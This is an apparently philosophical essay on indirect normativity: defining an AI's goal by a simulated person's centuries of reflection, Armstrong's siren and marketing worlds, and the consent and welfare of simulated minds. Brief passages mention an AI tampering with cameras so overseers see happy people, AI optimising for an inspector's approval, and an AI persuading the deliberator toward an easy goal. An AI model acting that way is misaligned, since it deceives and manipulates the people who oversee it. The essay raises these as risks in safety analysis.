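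Some people worry that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of a person would behave nothing like them. Christiano replies that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes a wrong prediction and researchers can reject it. His reply works well for errors that show up in ordinary behaviour but is less convincing for errors that appear only after centuries of thought.

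The nurse's behaviour alone doesn't show what she values. If she treats the loudest patient first, she may value quiet above everything, or she may value saving lives but give in to noise. Machine learning researchers have proved that observed behaviour can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Christiano's proposal relies instead on what the model would conclude after reflection, which he calls "explicit" extrapolation.

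### From a conclusion to a decision

Christiano later restated the idea in *Safe AI from question-answering*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Whenever the AI has to choose between two actions, it predicts which one the user would more likely think best after considering the situation at great length, and takes that action.

In a simplified version, the imagined user finishes by giving each of the two outcomes a utility between 0 and 1. She then chooses between the two actions at random, with probabilities that differ by the same amount as the utilities. If the outcomes are worth 0.8 and 0.5, she picks the better action with probability 0.65 and the worse one with probability 0.35.

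The random choice allows a short proof that only better predictions could produce better outcomes. Suppose the AI, called A, makes two decisions and ends with an outcome worth 0.5 to the user, while a rival, B, ends with one worth 0.8. Suppose also that the outcome is worth 0.6 if B makes the first decision and A makes the second. B's first decision is therefore worth 0.1 more than A's, which means that the user was 0.1 more likely to pick it. If B makes the second decision as well, the value rises by another 0.2. The two gains must add up to 0.3 whatever the mixed outcome is worth, so B must be the better predictor on average.

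Even with the proof, the result depends entirely on the imagined user and on how well the researchers have specified her. If she would reason badly, an AI that predicted her perfectly would act on her bad judgement.

### What isolation might do to her

The main problem, according to Christiano, is that nobody can run the deliberation, so nobody can test whether the definition is reasonable or train an AI on the right answers. The imagined user's experiences would also be completely unlike her everyday ones. Arbital gives the example of a user who becomes convinced she is in a simulation and starts to behave erratically. Christiano still thought the system would be more likely to work than to fail dangerously, but he took these problems as a reason to look for methods that developers can train and test.

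Experiments in much milder settings give some support to the worry. People chose differently in virtual reality than on paper, and they rejected more unfair offers when they thought an AI was learning from them. The imagined user would spend centuries in a simulation, knowing that an AI was learning from her. We can't predict from these experiments what she would conclude, but they make it unwise to assume that the setting would have no effect.

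Designers would also have to make choices that look technical but involve values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hunger makes people less generous and less able to think, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation. But the capacity to suffer is part of what makes people care about one another. A nurse who has not been hungry for 200 years might give little weight to a patient's missed meals. Leaving hunger out is therefore also a decision about what matters to moral judgement.

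Defenders can reply that circumstances shape reflection in real life too. People form their values while they are tired, short of money or surrounded by friends who agree with them. A deliberator with good health and unlimited time has obvious advantages, so showing that her surroundings would affect her isn't a sufficient objection. But when a nurse reasons badly on a real ward, patients and colleagues can correct her, and her mistakes affect a limited number of people. The isolated deliberator can be corrected only in ways that she or her designers thought of, and the AI might apply her conclusion to everyone.

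Another reply is to leave such problems to the deliberator. If critics can foresee that isolation will make her strange, she can foresee it too, and she might test each risky idea on a copy of herself before adopting it. Christiano is similarly open to delegating in *Indirect decision theory*, where he is not convinced that people must work out decision theory, the study of rational choice, themselves instead of leaving it to an AI.

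This reply works only for problems that she notices in time. She might miss one that a different person would have spotted, or recognise it only after her values have changed. Adding many different people would make an oversight less likely, but they could pressure one another to agree. Delegation is therefore a good reason not to demand a finished moral theory in advance, but the starting conditions still need to be designed carefully.

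### Siren worlds

The deliberator might choose a goal by examining possible futures and picking the best. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that this becomes dangerous if she examines too many. Any method of inspecting a future is much simpler than the future itself, so a future could pass every check and still be terrible where she didn't look.

Armstrong first imagines an evil AI that designs a "siren world", which seems irresistible but hides enormous suffering. The AI serves only to show that such a world is possible. If it is, a wide enough search will find it even if nobody designed it. He also describes "marketing worlds", in which everything serves to impress the inspector. These may hide no deliberate evil, but they are good at seeming good, which doesn't make them good. For example, puppets could spend all day showing a possible observer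 that they are happy, which people who are actually happy don't do.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose one possible world in a million is good and one in a billion is a marketing world.

| Worlds examined | Good worlds, on average | Marketing worlds, on average | Result of picking the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | Almost certainly a poor world |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | A marketing world |

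In the larger search, a world picked at random from those that passed inspection would be a marketing world only about 0.1% of the time. Armstrong therefore suggests accepting a world that is good enough instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. He also suggests examining only realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future lead to 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible worlds. That is probably too few to include a marketing world, provided none of the decisions hands control to an AI that optimises for the inspector's approval.

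Wu's reward model trained on meaningless labels showed the same effect on a small scale. A wider search raised its scores but not the quality of its picks.

The deliberator could know about siren worlds and follow Armstrong's advice, so the argument does not prove that she would be fooled. But the AI would still try to maximise whatever utility function she reported. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that maximising a slightly wrong function can have very different results from maximising the right one. A deliberator who took this seriously might give the AI limited instructions and let living people revise them.

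### Different ideal conditions, different answers

Even without trickery, two reasonable versions of the procedure might give different answers. Many philosophers have argued that what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned well. This view is plausible for simple mistakes. A nurse about to give a drug would want to stop if she knew that the patient was allergic to it. The view is harder to apply to her basic values, because she might learn more facts and still not know what to care about.

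Two models of the same nurse, given the same library, could reach different conclusions about what the assistant should do. One might spend her first 50 years reading about emergency medicine and decide that it should save as many lives as possible, while the other spends them reading about the experiences of dying people and decides that comfort often matters more. Each then reads what the other has read, but interprets it based on what she already believes. They may never agree, even though neither has made an obvious mistake, and there may be no fact about the original nurse that determines which of them represents her.

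If the designers let the nurse choose the conditions herself, she may be undecided or choose badly. Asking what conditions her ideal self would choose is circular, because the designers need to know the conditions before they can say who that self is. Her approval of the process afterwards is not enough either, since someone who has been effectively brainwashed may be grateful for it.

A fully informed deliberator would have a very different kind of mind from ours, because no human being could remember everything relevant to the future of humanity. She might care about things that the nurse could not understand, even with a patient explanation. It is then unclear why the nurse should defer to her rather than regard her as a well-informed stranger.

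Defenders can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar conclusions. Even if they don't, partial agreement would be useful. A thousand versions of the nurse might disagree about comfort and survival but all reject torture. An AI could then treat torture as forbidden and leave the rest to living people. This would be much more modest than giving it a complete utility function.

Christiano has suggested improving conditions in small steps, with people endorsing each one before taking the next. They might first remove the danger of a catastrophe, then decide how to go on once they are safer. This reduces the risk of ending up with an unrecognisable mind. He accepts that even the early steps involve value judgements, because a process that improves someone's thinking can strengthen some of their desires and weaken others.

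Agreement among all the versions would not settle who should obey them. If the nurse learned that she would become cruel after 200 years of ideal reflection, she could treat this as a warning about the process and keep her present values. Other people have even less reason to defer, since they had no say in choosing her. By contrast, about a thousand people were able to vote on the rules in the public constitution for Anthropic's chatbot. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to look for agreement among many people's improved wishes, because it seems more democratic. That proposal would still need rules for improving and combining those wishes.

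### Christiano's later version

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. For example, the AI might know that it has tampered with cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The report also contains a new version of indirect normativity.

Christiano says he changed the definition mainly because an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about the abstract process in the 2012 version. He also worried, to a lesser extent, that people in such strange circumstances would reach bad conclusions. In the new version, the AI predicts the answers of people who live in the real world under its protection, in futures that it could bring about. They say what they want for their own future, and can leave hard questions to later people who know more. Ideally, the people in the process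 would be indistinguishable from real people, so none of them would suspect that they existed only to help define the AI's goal.

This reduces the isolation but gives people a different reason to bias their answers. A person in one possible future might realise that an early decision was a mistake. If she says so, the AI may choose another future in which she never exists, so she has a reason to keep quiet. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to deal with this.

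He has also written that an idealised self's judgement is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't really work as a definition. The objections above support that view. People can check a guide against other evidence and ignore it when it seems wrong. An AI that treated her conclusion as the definition of goodness would have no reason to check it or ignore it.

### Whether there would be anyone inside

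The recorded person has an ordinary claim to informed consent, because researchers would be using a detailed record of how she thinks. If she agreed to help train a triage assistant, her consent would not cover using a model of her to decide what an AI should value. Whether anyone else has a claim depends first on how the AI predicts her conclusion.

An AI might use general knowledge about people to predict what the deliberator would conclude, just as a mathematician can estimate how many primes lie below a large number without listing them. This would probably not create anyone. But Arbital's *Mindcrime* warns that the best predictive model of a human might be detailed enough to be a person. "Mindcrime" is Bostrom's term for moral harm that takes place within an AI's own computations, such as simulating a frightened person to see what she would do and then deleting her.

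The number of simulated people could be very large. In Christiano's question-answering version, the AI consults the imagined user about every decision. If it simulated 200 years of conscious reflection for each of a million decisions, it would create 200 million years of experience. The definition also allows the user to simulate an entire civilisation while she thinks, which might create people who had not agreed to take part and did not know about the project.

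### Whether the original can consent for the simulation

Suppose a senior nurse agrees to let researchers simulate her for 200 years. The argument that her agreement isn't enough can be set out in premises:

1. A simulation that reproduces her thinking in enough detail might be conscious.
2. If it is conscious, it is someone whose interests matter.
3. This simulated nurse is not the same person as the original.
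4. One competent adult can't consent to serious burdens on behalf of another.
5. Being alone in a simulated environment for 200 years could be a serious burden.
6. The original's consent is therefore not enough to justify running a conscious simulation.

The premise about consciousness is uncertain. Some philosophers think the right pattern of information processing would be enough for experience, while others think experience requires a living brain. Researchers chose a model that gives the same answers as the real nurse, so the simulated nurse would say she was conscious whenever the real one would, and her testimony can't settle whether she is.

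If the simulated woman is conscious, it is hard to deny that her interests matter. Her loneliness would be just as bad for her on a computer as in a hospital. Whether she is the same person who signed the form is more controversial. She would remember signing it and might think, "I agreed to this," but the original would go home afterwards and she would not. Arbital similarly notes that the best model of a person may be a person without being the same person.

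A defender could argue that the original's choice also expresses the simulation's will, because the two women share every memory and value at the moment of copying. This is fairly persuasive for the first hour, but after 200 years a simulation of a 40-year-old would have spent five sixths of her remembered life in the simulation. Participants in long studies can usually withdraw even if they haven't changed, so consent given 200 years earlier would be weak authority over someone who had become so different.

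People sometimes consent on behalf of others, such as children and unconscious patients. But the simulated nurse would be a competent adult who could consent for herself, though only once she existed. Children don't consent to being born either, so the lack of advance consent doesn't show that creating her is wrong. However, parents have duties to their children and should eventually let them lead their own lives. Researchers who create a person to answer a question would owe her at least something similar.

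The premise about burdens depends on the environment. A simulated nurse with friends, interesting work and the freedom to leave might have a very good life. In that case, creating her could benefit her, and the argument would not show that researchers had wronged her, though the case against isolation would remain.

### What hypothetical consent could add

Researchers might say that the simulated nurse would have consented if they had been able to ask. Defenders of deception also rely on counterfactual consent, but their participants have at least agreed to take part in a study, even if they didn't know everything about it, while the simulated nurse hasn't agreed to anything.

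Hypothetical consent often affects how people should treat one another, which is puzzling because an agreement that nobody made doesn't seem to bind anyone. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed, and has a reason not to give a blood transfusion to one who would have refused it on religious grounds. In *Hypothetical Consent*, Enoch (2017) argues that the general objections to its importance fail in some cases. He distinguishes sovereignty from nonalienation, two concerns about autonomy.

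Sovereignty roughly means having the final say about one's own life. Nonalienation means that what happens to someone fits her deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can provide evidence of nonalienation. If the nurse has devoted her life to making AI safe, a simulation with the same commitments might find the work meaningful. But hypothetical consent can't give the simulation a say, because someone else would be predicting what she would have said.

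This makes hypothetical consent most useful before the simulation starts. If the original nurse would hate to wake up there, researchers should not run it. If she would welcome it, that is a reason to run it, but they should still ask the simulated nurse as soon as she can answer, because a prediction of her opinion is no substitute for her actual opinion.

They should also accept a refusal. Researchers could instead delete her and start again with slightly different lighting or a friendlier explanation until a copy agreed. If each copy had a 10% chance of agreeing, they would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance that at least one would agree (1 − 0.9^22). The final copy might agree sincerely, but the procedure would have disregarded everyone who said no.

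### Leaving the simulation

A right to withdraw means little to the simulated nurse if she has nowhere to go. She can't leave the simulation and return to her family, because the original nurse is already living with them. She might want to stop working but continue her life in the simulation, contact people outside, or end her existence. Researchers would have to prepare for these choices before they started.

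If they pause her and restart her later, she may not notice any gap. But if they never restart her, the pause may be the same as death from her point of view. Saving a copy before a pause is therefore a sensible precaution, although it doesn't give anyone permission to restart her whenever they like.

Safety could conflict with these rights. The AI might gain from persuading the deliberator to report a goal that was easy to achieve, so designers have good reason not to let it send her messages. But if the same barrier cuts her off from everyone, she can't ask a person for help. Designers could build a stop signal into the environment and arrange for people to respond to it, without giving the AI a way to contact her.

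Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a more general form of this conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that responsible AI development has to avoid both creating dangerous AI systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. The simplest way to avoid the conflict would be not to create such systems, but they think this may be unrealistic.

Researchers might also want to hide from the nurse that she is in a simulation, so that she behaves normally. If she is conscious, this would deceive her about her whole life, and a debriefing after 200 years could hardly repair that. Telling her at the start might change her conclusion, but a procedure that works only if she never learns she is in a simulation would be very difficult to justify.

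When the reflection ended, she would still have interests of her own. If she wanted to go on living, deleting her because she had answered the question would treat her as a tool that was no longer needed. The researchers would owe her a continued existence in decent conditions and some say over who could copy her. They should not have created her if they could not provide this.

### What depends on consciousness

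| Question | If the simulation can't be conscious | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to consent? | The original nurse, to the recording and the model | The original and the simulated nurse |
| Could isolation hurt anyone inside? | Probably not | Yes |
| Would hiding the setting deceive someone? | Not inside the simulation | Yes |
| Who can withdraw? | The original | Both, each for herself |
| What happens at the end? | The original's privacy still needs protection | The simulated nurse also has a claim to go on living |
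| Would the conclusion deserve authority? | The objections about isolation, search and ideal conditions apply | The same objections apply |

Whether the model is conscious makes little difference to the last row, because the researchers chose the model to match her answers. If a conscious model and an unconscious one output the same utility function, an AI that follows either will behave the same way.

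Even the first column is less certain than it looks. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom notes that it isn't obvious that a being needs experiences to have moral claims. He mainly argues for precaution under uncertainty, and gives the example of two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and hear what might be someone knocking. It would be reckless for them to release the poison on the grounds that the sound might only be the wind.

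Precaution gives researchers a reason to use the least detailed method that works, and to take inexpensive steps such as saving a model instead of deleting it. It doesn't require them to treat every prediction of a person as a person. The developer of the mock ward can pay a nurse to spend a few months considering the hard cases, talking to patients and colleagues, and revising her judgements as she sees fit. It doesn't need to simulate her for centuries to find out what she thinks after reflection.
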